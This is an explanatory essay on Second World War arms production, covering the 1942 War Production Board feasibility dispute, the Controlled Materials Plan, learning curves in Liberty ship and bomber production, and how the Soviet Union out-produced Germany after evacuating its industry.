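The tank goals were part of a much larger list of requirements. By early 1942 the Army, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the officials supplying the Allies had all raised their requests, and no single authority had matched the total to what the country could make. The War Production Board's Planning Committee took up the problem. The economist Robert Nathan chaired the committee, and Simon Kuznets, who had produced the first official estimates of American national income, headed its research section.

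*The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein 2001) shows how the two men used national accounts, then very new, to test the military plans. They estimated how much the whole economy could produce and how much of that could go to war while leaving civilians an acceptable standard of living, and they checked the answer against supplies of labour and raw materials. The committee had their results in February 1942. National income of $105–110 billion in 1942 would allow $40 billion for munitions and war construction, and income of about $125 billion in 1943 would allow $60 billion. Pay and food for the armed forces would cost another $7 billion in 1942 and $10 billion in 1943.

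On 17 March the committee set the requests beside these limits.

| Date of estimate | For the year | Requested ($ billion) | Judged feasible ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 1942 | 62.6 | 40 |
| March 1942 | 1943 | 110 | 60 |
| September 1942 | 1942 | 55 | 45–47 |
| October 1942 | 1943 | 92, or 97 with unfilled orders from 1942 | 75 |

The March requests for 1943, together with military pay and food, would have taken 96 per cent of the expected national income. By the autumn, the requests had come down and the economists had raised their estimate for 1943 by at least a quarter, though their earlier and later estimates may not use the same prices. Comparing the March figure of $110 billion with the $75–80 billion that Kuznets thought possible in September therefore exaggerates the gap between the requests and the economists' estimate by then.

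Kuznets argued that an impossible target would do harm because the government could not keep all the parts of an oversized programme in balance. He granted that a high goal might make everyone work harder, and that an oversized programme would be fairly harmless if it stayed balanced. But he expected contractors to compete for the same steel and labour, leaving the country with new plants that had no materials and with the incomplete and stranded weapons that Army officers had warned of in March. He already saw signs of this. Output of easy items was running well above schedule, while many of the harder items and components were far behind.

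Kuznets based his case mainly on how fast production had been rising and how fast it could plausibly rise next, not on a shortage of any one material. In October Stacy May, the board's chief statistician, confirmed the result with figures on material shortages. Under the existing programme, copper would fall short by 26 per cent and aluminium by 14 per cent.

The September report also proposed a supreme war production council, in which people responsible for strategy, production and social policy would set the programme together. This angered the Army almost as much as the report's arithmetic. Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's Services of Supply, replied that he was not impressed by the economists' judgments and that the report should be hidden from "thoughtful men". Time's *Here Comes The Army* presented his wider struggle with Nelson as the old wartime fight between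 soldiers and civilians. The dispute also involved strategy. The Hoover Institution's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of Jim Lacey's book on the dispute, reports that Somervell and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, believed American industry could support a decisive invasion of Europe in 1943, though Marshall later reluctantly changed his mind.

The War Production Board took up the report on 6 October. Somervell objected that lower targets would force the Army to recalculate its whole supply programme, but he admitted that the 1942 goals would probably be met about three months late. Blaisdell pointed out afterwards that scheduling for such a delay meant conceding that the goals were too high. Henderson suggested that if the Joint Chiefs of Staff could not fight a war on $90 billion, the country should find some who could.

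Kuznets then suggested that the board move some deliveries into 1944 rather than cut the programme, which would let the military give in without saying so. By his calculation, aircraft, merchant ships and aid to the Allies would take about $49 billion of the $75 billion available in 1943. If the board left those untouched, everything else would have to shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion, and much of the cut would come from equipment for the ground army.

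On 13 October the board resolved that the 1943 programme was beyond the country's capacity, and six days later Nelson asked the Joint Chiefs to choose what to postpone. In late November they cut the programme to about $80 billion. HistoryNet reports that the rivals compromised after two weeks, which fits the angriest part of the quarrel. But the cut came more than eight months after the committee's first formal warning, and the services kept placing contracts throughout that period.

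Later figures support the economists on the main point. The War Production Board eventually put 1943 munitions output at $56.4 billion, using a broader definition than Goldsmith's. The March requests had included $95 billion of munitions for that year, about two thirds more, excluding construction. For 1942, the September report predicted a shortfall of 15 to 18 per cent. Nelson later reported a shortfall of about 13 per cent, according to Time, although his totals seem to cover more kinds of spending.

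The committee was less reliable on individual weapons and tended to be too optimistic. In March 1942 it proposed a goal of at least 105,000 aircraft for 1943, but the most American factories built in any year of the war was 96,379, in 1944.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Even with lower targets, the government had to decide who would get the steel. At first, officials gave each contract a priority rating, and a manufacturer had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. But no official wanted the blame for a late project, so nearly everything became A-1. Contractors could pass ratings on to their suppliers, and they too used A-1 for nearly everything. The government then divided A-1 into ten grades and later added AAA above them all. Soon even a firm with a high rating could not be sure of getting metal.

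Planners also lacked basic information. The Army and Navy Munitions Board estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper over two years, but the real figure was nearly a million tons. In 1942 the War Production Board asked manufacturers to report their contracts and stocks so that it could decide each firm's supplies itself, but it had too few staff to process the answers.

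Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board, designed the replacement. His Controlled Materials Plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium, on the theory that whoever controlled those three would control most other production indirectly. Landon-Lane and Rockoff set out the procedure:

1. Seven "claimant agencies", among them the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, told the board how much of each metal their programmes needed.
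2. The board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. Each agency trimmed its programme to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors.
4. Contractors passed part of their share to subcontractors, as numbered allotments that worked like ration tickets.
5. Mills filled the orders that carried valid numbers and reported their shipments to the board.

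Makers of parts that many industries used, such as hardware, got their allotments directly from the board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

In the last quarter of 1943, for instance, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5 per cent more than the expected supply. The board allotted 16.9 million, still about a tenth more than it expected the mills to make. It may have done this to keep the mills under pressure.

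Under the old priorities system, officials could issue ratings for steel that did not exist. The plan was meant to allot steel from a fixed total, so an agency that wanted more steel for one weapon had to give up another.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that the Controlled Materials Plan came too late to have been the breakthrough of American mobilization, as historians had treated it for decades. The journalist Eliot Janeway, for example, credited the plan with flooding the fighting fronts with firepower and pointed to the leap in output between 1942 and 1943. The War Production Board announced the plan in November 1942, began a trial in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. By then munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime maximum. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested monthly production figures for changes in trend. In most series, growth sped up in January 1942,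 just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, two months before the trial began.

They also found that allotments went unused. In the third quarter of 1943 the agencies passed on only 93 per cent of the carbon steel they had received, which suggests that the metal was no longer very scarce. Nathan had expected this. In October 1942 he told his committee that the plan would come too late to influence the 1943 goals much. Two weeks later he told it that a shortage of materials was not holding up munitions at the time.

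This is strong evidence against Janeway, though it does not show that allocation was unnecessary. Steel was easier to find in mid-1943 partly because the Joint Chiefs had cut their programme the previous November. Losman and colleagues still judge the plan very workable and credit it with resolving most materials problems by the end of 1943. The plan may well have reduced waste and quarrelling near the peak, but it cannot explain how the country reached that peak.

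### Business, government and waste

Historians disagree about who deserves credit for American war production. Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) gives most of it to businessmen, above all Knudsen and the builder Henry Kaiser, and to their skill in mass production. Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) stresses public investment and close government control of contracts, and argues that business leaders worked hard to convince the public that private enterprise had done it alone.

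Paul Koistinen also gives the state a central role, but he thinks it directed the economy badly. He argues that Nelson should have stood up to the industrialists on his own staff, forced the military to obey the board, and given labour, New Dealers and small firms a real say. Gropman reports wide agreement with the first two criticisms but little with the third. The division of wartime gains gives some support to Koistinen's complaint about business. At the height of the war, after tax and inflation, corporate profits were up more than 100 per cent, while labour had gained 21 per cent.

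The Detroit tank plant fits neither side's account perfectly. The government paid for it, owned it and bought everything it made. Chrysler designed the production process and ran the plant, and the Army would probably have done both jobs less well. Herman's account is persuasive about the factory floor but less so about 1940 and 1941, when many firms with the necessary skills would not risk their own money on weapons plants.

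Output rose fastest in 1942, when government direction was most confused, which is a difficulty for Wilson's side. The government had neither a working materials plan nor an agency with undisputed authority until 1943. This suggests that its money and orders did far more than its planning to raise output. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to the California gold rush of 1849, with firms rushing towards profitable contracts and the market doing much of the coordinating. The comparison is useful, but in the mobilization the government was both financing new plants and buying what they made.

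In practice, officials often used price incentives. To get more copper, the government paid producers a premium of 17 cents a pound only on output above a quota. The premiums cost almost $25 million in 1943. By Losman and colleagues' figures, raising the price of all copper would have cost more than five times as much.

Gropman argues that the mobilization was slower and more wasteful than its reputation suggests. The government took from August 1939 to May 1943 to arrive at an agency that worked, and he believes that a better organized country could have produced more weapons sooner and perhaps shortened the war. He cites the historian Alan Milward's point that some new factories never had any prospect of getting enough raw materials. Planning Committee staff also found waste inside the plants. In making 22 types of aircraft engine, 73 per cent of the steel ended up as scrap, although the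 committee was unsure whether that was abnormal for such work.

He also points out that American industrial output grew by 45 per cent from 1941 to 1944, not much more than the 38 per cent of 1921 to 1924. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because 1921 was a deep slump and the recovery that followed did not require firms to replace cars with bombers. Still, it shows that the wartime achievement was less the total growth than how much of industry changed its products.

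The unneeded factories and the months of argument over cars and targets were wasteful, but Gropman does not estimate how much sooner production could have peaked without them. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think that much of the delay was the time it takes to build and equip a plant. Chrysler took eight months to go from a contract to its first tank. A better agency in Washington could not have shortened that by much, but it could have got more companies to start in 1940.

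## How much production sped up through experience

A new factory's first tank or aircraft took far more work than its thousandth. Workers learned their jobs, engineers corrected the tools and drawings, and managers worked out how to get parts to the right place on time. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who later headed American aircraft production, published a formula for this in 1936. For a given model built in a given plant, he proposed that cost falls as a power of the number of aircraft the plant has already made:

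cost = A × (cumulative output)^(−α)

- Cost is the money or labour hours needed for one more unit.
- Cumulative output is the number of units the plant has made so far.
- A is the cost of the first unit.
- α sets how quickly cost falls. If α is zero, experience has no effect.

Economists call this Wright's law. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(−α), so the learning rate, which is the percentage fall in cost with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−α). Wright found a rate of about 20 per cent for aircraft, which means α was about 0.32.

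Suppose a plant needs 100,000 labour hours for its tenth bomber and has a learning rate of 20 per cent. By the 160th bomber, its cumulative output has doubled four times, and each bomber needs about 41,000 hours (0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of the starting figure). The next four doublings would bring the same percentage fall, but the plant would have to build another 2,400 bombers.

Learning rates vary widely between products. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1984 review by Dutton and Thomas in which the vast majority of rates lay between 5 and 40 per cent. For minerals and fossil fuels, the rate is mostly close to zero.

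### Liberty ships

The most famous wartime example is the Liberty ship, a plain cargo ship built to one standard design. American yards completed 2,710 between 1941 and 1945. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel laying to delivery. By 1943 the average was about 42 days. Labour hours per ship fell less steeply, from more than a million on the earliest ships to about half a million.

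Building time fell faster than labour hours per ship because a yard can finish a ship sooner without saving labour, by putting more people on it at once or welding large sections together before they reach the slipway. Labour hours per ship are therefore the better measure of learning. In November 1942 one of Henry Kaiser's yards launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel, but this was a publicity feat and did not reflect normal work.

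Allan Searle of the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated in 1945 that the labour hours needed to build a Liberty ship fell by 12 to 24 per cent each time a yard's output doubled. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that Searle's rates varied more between yards than between types of ship within the same yard, which suggests that good management contributed greatly to the gains. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in hours to what yards and workers had learned from production, and Liberty ships became a textbook case of "learning by doing".

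That explanation works only if the yards kept roughly the same equipment and the later ships were as good as the earlier ones. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used historical records that earlier economists had not seen and found that neither was true at Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme. Output per worker there rose as capital per worker increased and ship quality fell. Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

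The remaining contribution of experience is less clear. Lafond and colleagues summarize the published version of Thompson's study (2001) as showing that labour productivity rose mostly because of the added capital. But Thompson also reports learning exponents of 0.21 and 0.26 in that version, or about 14 and 16 per cent per doubling. Experience therefore still mattered, though less than Rapping had thought.

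Yards also learned from one another. Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, extended the data to 57 types of ship and examined how experience with other designs and in other yards affected productivity. They found that this experience may have raised productivity more than a yard's own practice did, but that only a small part of what one yard learned reached any other.

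The two results are compatible because there was so much experience elsewhere to learn from. Suppose a yard has built 50 ships and other yards have built 1,500. If each outside ship teaches it only a twentieth as much as one of its own, together they teach it as much as 75 of its own. These numbers are invented, and Lafond and colleagues warn that the real estimates depend on how one measures experience.

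Liberty shipbuilders seem to have retained what they learned from experience. Earlier studies estimated that they forgot quickly, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero.

### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, reached enormous output only after a long delay. Before Ford built the plant, Ford executive Charles Sorensen visited Consolidated's San Diego factory, which was making B-24 bombers almost by hand. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) quotes his impression of an aircraft "put together as a tailor would cut and fit a suit of clothes". Sorensen proposed building the B-24 on an assembly line instead, at a rate of one an hour.

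Ford broke ground on the plant in April 1941 and finished 56 bombers there in all of 1942. Monthly output rose from 31 bombers in January 1943 to 190 in June, 26 months after construction began, and to 365 in December. In 1944 it passed 400 a month, close to the promised rate.

Ford gave design changes as one reason for the delay. As it did for cars, the company had used hard steel for its dies, the shaped blocks that press metal into parts. These suited long runs of identical parts but were expensive to alter whenever the Army wanted changes. The plant also needed tens of thousands of workers, but it stood in farmland with little housing.

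Learning explains only part of the rise in Willow Run's output during 1943. Between the end of January and the end of December, the plant's cumulative output doubled roughly five times. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, that would have cut the hours per bomber by about two thirds, so the same workforce could have built three times as many. But monthly output rose twelve-fold, and the remaining factor of four must have come from more workers, longer hours and the completion of the plant.

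The Army Air Forces and the War Production Board partly solved the problem of changing designs by buying standard aircraft from the factories and sending them to separate modification centres, which fitted weapons and made other alterations. This let the main plants keep repeating the same work. Boeing's Seattle plant, for instance, froze the basic design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 of an eventual 6,981.

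Seattle also shows that the gains did not come mainly from individual workers becoming more skilled. Many of the craftsmen who had built the first B-17s joined the forces or became supervisors, and most of their replacements had never worked in a factory. Yet output per hour rose by 240 per cent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war. Boeing divided the aircraft into more sections so that people could work on them without getting in each other's way. It also cut the stocks of parts on the shop floor and drew pictures of each job for newcomers.

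### Experience or the passage of time

Costs can fall for reasons unrelated to a plant's own output, such as better machine tools or ideas from other industries. When output grows steadily over the same years, this fall in costs looks just like learning from experience.

Using a model that Lafond and colleagues set out, the economist William Nordhaus showed that plotting cost against cumulative output can suggest learning where there was none. Suppose the cost of a product falls by 5 per cent a year however much is made, and its output grows by 20 per cent a year. Cumulative output will then also grow by about 20 per cent a year. The plot will give an exponent of 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25, which is equivalent to a learning rate of 16 per cent, even though production experience did not reduce the cost. Lower costs can also raise output, because customers buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

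Lafond and colleagues chose wartime production because it largely avoids both problems. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, with little regard to price, and output rose quickly, levelled off and then fell. For example, production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling even as output fell, which suggests that accumulated experience, rather than the pace of production, explains the decline in hours.

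They then added a term for time to Wright's formula:

cost = A × (cumulative output)^(−α) × e^(−at)

Here t is time in months and a is the monthly fall in cost from everything other than experience. They estimated α and a from three sets of data. The table converts their exponents into learning rates.

| Data | Number of series | Learning rate with experience alone (%) | Learning rate with time included (%) | Share of cost decline due to time (%) |
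|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 16 | 14 | 33 |
| Unit costs of munitions of all kinds | 523 | 7 | 4 | 60 |
| War Department contract prices | 7 | 12 | 7 | 54 |

Overall, experience and the passage of time account for roughly equal parts of the decline. The labour figures in the table come from month-to-month changes. A simpler fit of hours to experience gives 20 per cent, the same as Wright's original figure.

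Labour hours per unit fell by an average of 6.6 per cent a month, while unit costs and contract prices fell by only 0.8 per cent. One reason for the gap is that most of the labour series cover aircraft, which improved unusually fast. Another is that new machinery reduces labour hours by more than it reduces total cost, which includes the machinery. The labour figures for bombers alone would therefore have greatly overstated the improvement in munitions in general.

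The labour estimates hold up under different statistical methods, but the effect of experience on contract prices disappears when the model includes a separate time trend for each branch of the War Department. Results also varied widely between individual products.

### Practice or pressure

Another difficulty is that an ordinary learning curve partly reflects good plants getting more orders, because the government tended to give orders to plants it expected to deliver. Ilzetzki found that aircraft production lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive over the previous twelve months.

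His data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. Each manufacturer reported every month how many labour hours had gone into the last aircraft it delivered. To separate demand from a plant's own merits, he predicted its orders from the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers. The Army might well have preferred Boeing to Douglas because Boeing was more efficient, but it wanted more bombers and fewer trainers because of how the war was going.

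Using this method, Ilzetzki estimates that a 1 per cent increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a per cent within a year. The gain was 60 per cent larger in plants that used their buildings and machines most intensively at the start. He calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with spare capacity can meet a new order by adding a shift, but a plant that is already full has to find a better way of working. The full plants sent more work to subcontractors and held down absenteeism better, and there is some evidence that they adopted assembly-line methods sooner.

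This is hard to reconcile fully with Lafond and colleagues, who find almost no effect from the current rate of production once they allow for experience and time. Ilzetzki finds that the effect of experience fades very quickly once he allows for current production. Individual cases also differ. Ford's armoured car went on getting cheaper to build as output fell, but productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped growing when production was scaled back. Ilzetzki says that the two effects are too closely linked in his data to separate with confidence, and that rapid forgetting could explain his result. Thompson's evidence from the shipyards makes rapid forgetting less likely, at least for ships. On either view, the improvement came only after large orders.

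Ilzetzki's totals also show roughly how much productivity contributed to the growth of the whole aircraft industry. Labour hours and factory floor space each grew to about 2.5 times their January 1942 level, while the number of aircraft produced grew to about 3.5 times. Higher productivity therefore added about 40 per cent to output, much less than the extra workers and buildings did. The count of aircraft understates the gain because the industry was moving to heavier models. Measured by aircraft weight, productivity rose by roughly 250 per cent.

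### Why manufacturing as a whole became less productive

Losman and colleagues take the conventional view that large increases in labour productivity were among the causes of the American wartime boom. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds nearly the opposite for manufacturing as a whole. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944. From 1941 to 1948 it fell by 1.4 per cent a year, which left it about 9 per cent lower than before the war.

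This is compatible with steep learning curves because most manufacturers had to start again on products they had never made. A car factory might produce $100 worth of goods per hour of labour, then switch to tanks and at first produce only $40 worth. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, a sixteen-fold rise in cumulative output cuts the labour in each tank to 41 per cent of its original level. The factory now produces $98 worth an hour, still slightly less than when it made cars. When peace comes, it has to change products again, and much of what it learned about tanks is of no use.

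Field gives much the same explanation in *The Economic Consequences of US Mobilization for the Second World War*, his 2025 reply to a symposium on his work. Productivity fell because the product mix changed so suddenly, and most of the learning applied only to particular products. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) quotes him as saying that the worst disruption came in 1942 and that the gains from learning were visible between 1942 and 1943.

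Field names the economist Robert Gordon as a sceptic of this view. The value of bombers is hard to compare with the value of cars, so the estimates for individual war years are shaky. Field relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948, two years when factories made mostly civilian goods. That comparison is more convincing, although it spans the upheaval of converting to war production and then back again.

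### What a planner could have predicted in 1941

Wright's formula was five years old in 1941, and the American government later used it to negotiate prices with aircraft makers. If a plant was already running and had a settled design, a planner who knew the formula could have reasonably forecast that hours per aircraft would fall by about a fifth with each doubling of output. That was enough to estimate how many workers the plant would need for its next thousand aircraft, or to judge whether its asking price was too high.

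Even this forecast would have had a wide margin of error. Searle's rates for Liberty ships ran from 12 to 24 per cent. After four doublings, a yard would need 60 per cent of its original hours at the bottom of that range and 33 per cent at the top. All these yards were building the same ship, and nobody could have known in advance which would be well managed.

Planners also could not use the formula to predict dates, because it begins with the first unit. Ilzetzki finds that spending on new aircraft factory buildings typically led to usable floor space about nine months later. Willow Run took much longer to reach volume production, mostly for reasons unrelated to the slope of a learning curve. A planner in 1941 could not have known how often the Army would change the B-24, or how hard it would be to house the workers.

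Total output was even harder to predict. American factories far exceeded Roosevelt's goal of 50,000 aircraft, which most people had thought nearly impossible. The War Production Board's economists later set an aircraft goal that proved too high. Total output depended mainly on how many plants the government would pay for, how soon they would open and how many people they could hire, so a better estimate of the learning rate would not have corrected either mistake.

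## How the Soviet Union out-produced Germany after losing its western industry

Soviet managers had to dismantle many of their war plants ahead of the German advance in 1941 and rebuild them far to the east. Yet in 1942 the Soviet Union made 24,700 tanks and self-propelled guns (artillery mounted on tracked vehicles), while Germany made 6,200. This was possible partly because the Soviet Union had begun converting its economy to war more than ten years before the invasion.

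### An arms industry built in peacetime

Russia's defeat in the First World War shaped Soviet planning. The tsarist government had failed to supply its soldiers with munitions or its cities with food, and revolution followed. In 1928 a Red Army intelligence report, "Future war", predicted that the next conflict would require thousands of aircraft and tanks, which Soviet industry could not yet supply. According to Harrison's chapter in *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), which he edited with Broadberry, Stalin responded by rearming when no country was about to attack. Defence's share of national product rose from just over 1 per cent in 1928 to 8 per cent in 1937 and 17 per cent in 1940. In 1939 Soviet factories made 7,480 combat aircraft, a tenth fewer than Germany, and 2,986 tanks, two fifths more than Germany.

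New arms factories could not fill all the orders, so the government also gave work to civilian industry. Hundreds of civilian producers were supplying ammunition, tank parts and special steels well before the invasion, according to *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II* (Harrison, 1994). Specialized arms plants employed about 1.6 million people in 1940, and perhaps as many again supplied those plants with materials, power and components. Civilian plants that had already made tank parts had much less to learn in 1941 than Chrysler had in 1940.

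Factories, towns and ministries also had mobilization plans, which were useful for switching civilian plants to war work but unrealistic about the war itself. They were based on a short campaign ending in a Soviet victory, so they provided for far less ammunition than the army would need. Most arms plants stood in the south and west, within reach of an invader, because it was cheaper to expand where suppliers already were. Nobody planned to evacuate them. Harrison explains in *Barbarossa* (1992) that after the purges of 1937 and 1938 it was treasonous to suggest that an enemy might get deep into Soviet territory.

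The early start had other drawbacks. Soviet industry built more than 25,000 combat aircraft between 1930 and 1940, but many were close to obsolete by 1941. The purges also disrupted planning and lowered productivity. Soviet living standards were no higher in the late 1930s than a decade earlier, because arms and construction had absorbed all the growth in output.

Soviet munitions output came close to its peak at the end of 1942. The conversion lag was about eighteen months measured from the invasion, or about fourteen years measured from the 1928 report. The longer figure is the better guide to how long a poor country takes to build an arms industry.

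### Moving the factories

Germany invaded on 22 June 1941. Two days later the Soviet government created an evacuation council, and three senior officials, Lazar Kaganovich, Nikolai Shvernik and Alexei Kosygin, took charge of moving industry. They had no plan to follow. Stalin's war cabinet, formed on 30 June, likewise divided the rest of the war economy among individual leaders. Georgy Malenkov took aircraft, Vyacheslav Molotov took tanks, and Lavrenty Beria took guns and ammunition. Each could issue orders without consulting the others.

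Harrison notes that local managers and officials carried out much of the evacuation on their own initiative, without permission from Moscow. Meanwhile the state planning commission, Gosplan, kept drawing up plans for factories that the Germans had already captured.

According to Soviet histories, 1,523 industrial enterprises moved east in the second half of 1941. At each plant, workers had to stop production, remove the machinery and load it onto trains. Thieves looted some trains on the way. In the Urals, western Siberia and the Volga region, managers had to find buildings, electricity, metal, housing and food before they could restart production. They also had to find workers, because many skilled men had died at the front or were living under German occupation. In early 1942 the aircraft industry had 215,000 unfilled jobs. The main arms ministries recruited 853,000 people that year, a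 third of them jobless civilians whom the state conscripted for war work.

Aircraft factory no. 18 started 1941 in Voronezh, south of Moscow, where it built the Il-2, an armoured ground-attack aircraft. It moved to Kuibyshev, on the Volga, in October and November and assembled its first aircraft there in December. On 23 December Stalin sent the director a furious telegram, complaining that the factory was making only one Il-2 a day when the Red Army needed them like air and bread. By the end of the war the factory had built 15,099 Il-2s, which Harrison identifies as the longest production run of any Soviet wartime aircraft.

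The eastern regions' share of aircraft factories rose from 7 per cent in 1940 to 77 per cent in 1942. Harrison describes these factories as east of the Urals, but the figure almost certainly includes the Volga region, since several of the largest plants, including no. 18, were there.

The effect on output appears in his quarterly figures, given here as monthly averages.

| | Aircraft | All tanks | Medium and heavy tanks | Guns | Shells, bombs and mortar rounds (millions) |
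|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941, first quarter | 993 | 349 | 265 | 1,247 | 3.8 |
| Second quarter | 993 | 455 | 365 | 2,020 | 5.3 |
| Third quarter | 2,200 | 660 | 477 | 4,605 | 9.9 |
| Fourth quarter | 1,059 | 732 | 384 | 5,644 | 8.7 |
| 1942, first quarter | 1,247 | 1,561 | 715 | 7,990 | 6.3 |
| Second quarter | 2,001 | 2,112 | 1,084 | 9,889 | 8.7 |
| Third quarter | 2,463 | 2,366 | 1,549 | 12,781 | 13.7 |
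| Fourth quarter | 2,768 | 2,200 | 1,688 | 12,037 | 14.7 |

Arms output jumped in the first three months of the war as plants used their spare capacity, the government lengthened the working day, and civilian producers returned to the arms work they had done before. Then aircraft output halved and production of medium and heavy tanks fell by a fifth. Total tank output kept rising only because factories made more light tanks, which were easier to build but much less useful against German armour.

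The evacuation caused only part of the fall in output, because the arms plants that kept working were running out of supplies. By the end of 1941, total industrial production had fallen to half its pre-war level. Mills and workshops had almost stopped making ball bearings, cable and rolled non-ferrous metals, and the railways were carrying about a third of their usual freight. Ammunition output did not reach its low point until early 1942.

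Production of medium and heavy tanks passed its earlier peak within about six months, but aircraft production took a year, probably because aircraft needed more kinds of specialized parts. In December 1941 the industry made only 24 per cent of its planned aircraft engines.

### German and Soviet output compared

Harrison gives both countries' production in physical units, which avoids having to price weapons. The figures below are in thousands, and the tank rows include self-propelled guns.

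| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, Soviet Union | 2.8 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| Tanks, Germany | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Combat aircraft, Soviet Union | 8.3 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| Combat aircraft, Germany | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Guns, Soviet Union | 15 | 41 | 128 | 130 | 122 |
| Guns, Germany | 6 | 22 | 41 | 74 | 148 |

The Soviet production lead was greatest in 1942, when the fighting was most evenly balanced. By 1944 Germany was making more guns and slightly more combat aircraft than the Soviet Union, but it was losing on every front.

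These counts exaggerate the Soviet advantage in 1942. Nearly two fifths of that year's Soviet tanks were light ones. The German figures leave out the occupied countries, including Czechoslovakia, which may be one reason Mearsheimer counts 9,200 German tanks for 1942 rather than 6,200. Germany also built 244 submarines that year, while the Soviet Union completed only 19 major warships. When Goldsmith added up all munitions by value, the Soviet lead for 1942 was about four to three, not four to one. Harrison's rough estimate for 1941 to 1944 is five to three.

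Soviet munitions output rose between 1940 and 1942 mostly because each worker produced more. Total output in 1942 was 3.2 times its 1940 level (Harrison 1989, *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945*). Employment in specialized arms production grew only 1.5 times, from 1.6 to 2.4 million, so output per worker must have roughly doubled. In the American aircraft industry, by contrast, extra workers and floor space contributed much more than productivity to the number of aircraft built.

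Longer hours account for some but not most of the Soviet gain. Across engineering and metalworking, value added per hour rose by 82 per cent between 1940 and 1942. In Germany, output per munitions worker fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941, did not return to its 1939 level until 1942, and grew mostly after that.

### What is left after elimination

Harrison tries to explain the Soviet lead by ruling out possible causes one at a time.

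Around 1940 Germany had 15.1 million industrial workers and the Soviet Union had 13.8 million. Estimates of Soviet output per worker range from about 80 per cent of the German level to 40 per cent or less, so Soviet industry could probably produce much less than German industry. The war then widened the gap, as Germany gained the factories of western Europe and the Soviet Union lost much of its own industry.

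The Soviet Union had far more land, minerals and farm workers than Germany, but many of the minerals were out of reach without new railways, and the farm workers were hard to spare. Farming took 57 per cent of the Soviet workforce, against 26 per cent in Germany, yet it fed people less well. When the state moved workers from farms into factories, food soon ran so short that the state had to send some of them back. Germany also used far more forced labour in its arms plants. By 1944 it had 3.5 million foreign workers and prisoners of war in war production, a third of the munitions workforce. Of the 853,000 people who joined the main Soviet arms ministries in 1942, only 68,000 came from the camps and settlements of the NKVD, the security police.

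Germany and the Soviet Union were about equally prepared in 1940, so preparation does not explain the gap either. Both had spent years investing in steel, fuel and arms capacity, and both had poor mobilization plans. In August 1939 the German high command complained that plans were complete only for steel, chemicals and synthetic oil. The strain of rapid rearmament had also lowered productivity in both countries, which left room for a later recovery.

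The remaining explanation is the way each country made its weapons. Soviet factories built a few types in very large numbers, while German factories built many types in smaller numbers. Harrison supports this by counting the types in production in 1944, before and after Speer's reforms that year.

| Types in production, 1944 | Germany, January | Germany, after reforms | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
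| Artillery | 26 | 8 | 5 |
| Anti-tank guns | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Anti-aircraft guns | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Tanks and armoured vehicles | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Aircraft | 42 | 5 | 18 |

Soviet aircraft production runs varied widely in size. Between 1941 and 1945, 34 factories built 23 models of aircraft in 70 separate runs. The eight longest runs averaged 11,000 aircraft and accounted for three fifths of the total, but the other 62 averaged only 900.

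German officers asked for specialized weapons and frequent improvements and accepted the loss of output, while Soviet officers preferred weapons that were cheap, sturdy and simple enough for conscripts to use. Germany also had 5.3 million workers in small craft workshops, two and a half times as many as the Soviet Union, where Stalin's government had suppressed rural handicrafts and attacked craft traditions in the factories. Harrison therefore disagrees with Overy's view that bureaucracy held Germany back. Procurement was bureaucratic in both countries, but their armies used it to demand different kinds of weapon.

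Mass production was surely important, but estimating its effect by eliminating other causes probably gives it too much credit. This method attributes to mass production everything the other listed causes fail to explain, including the effects of any cause missing from the list. The counts of weapon types also come from 1944, two years after the Soviet lead was greatest.

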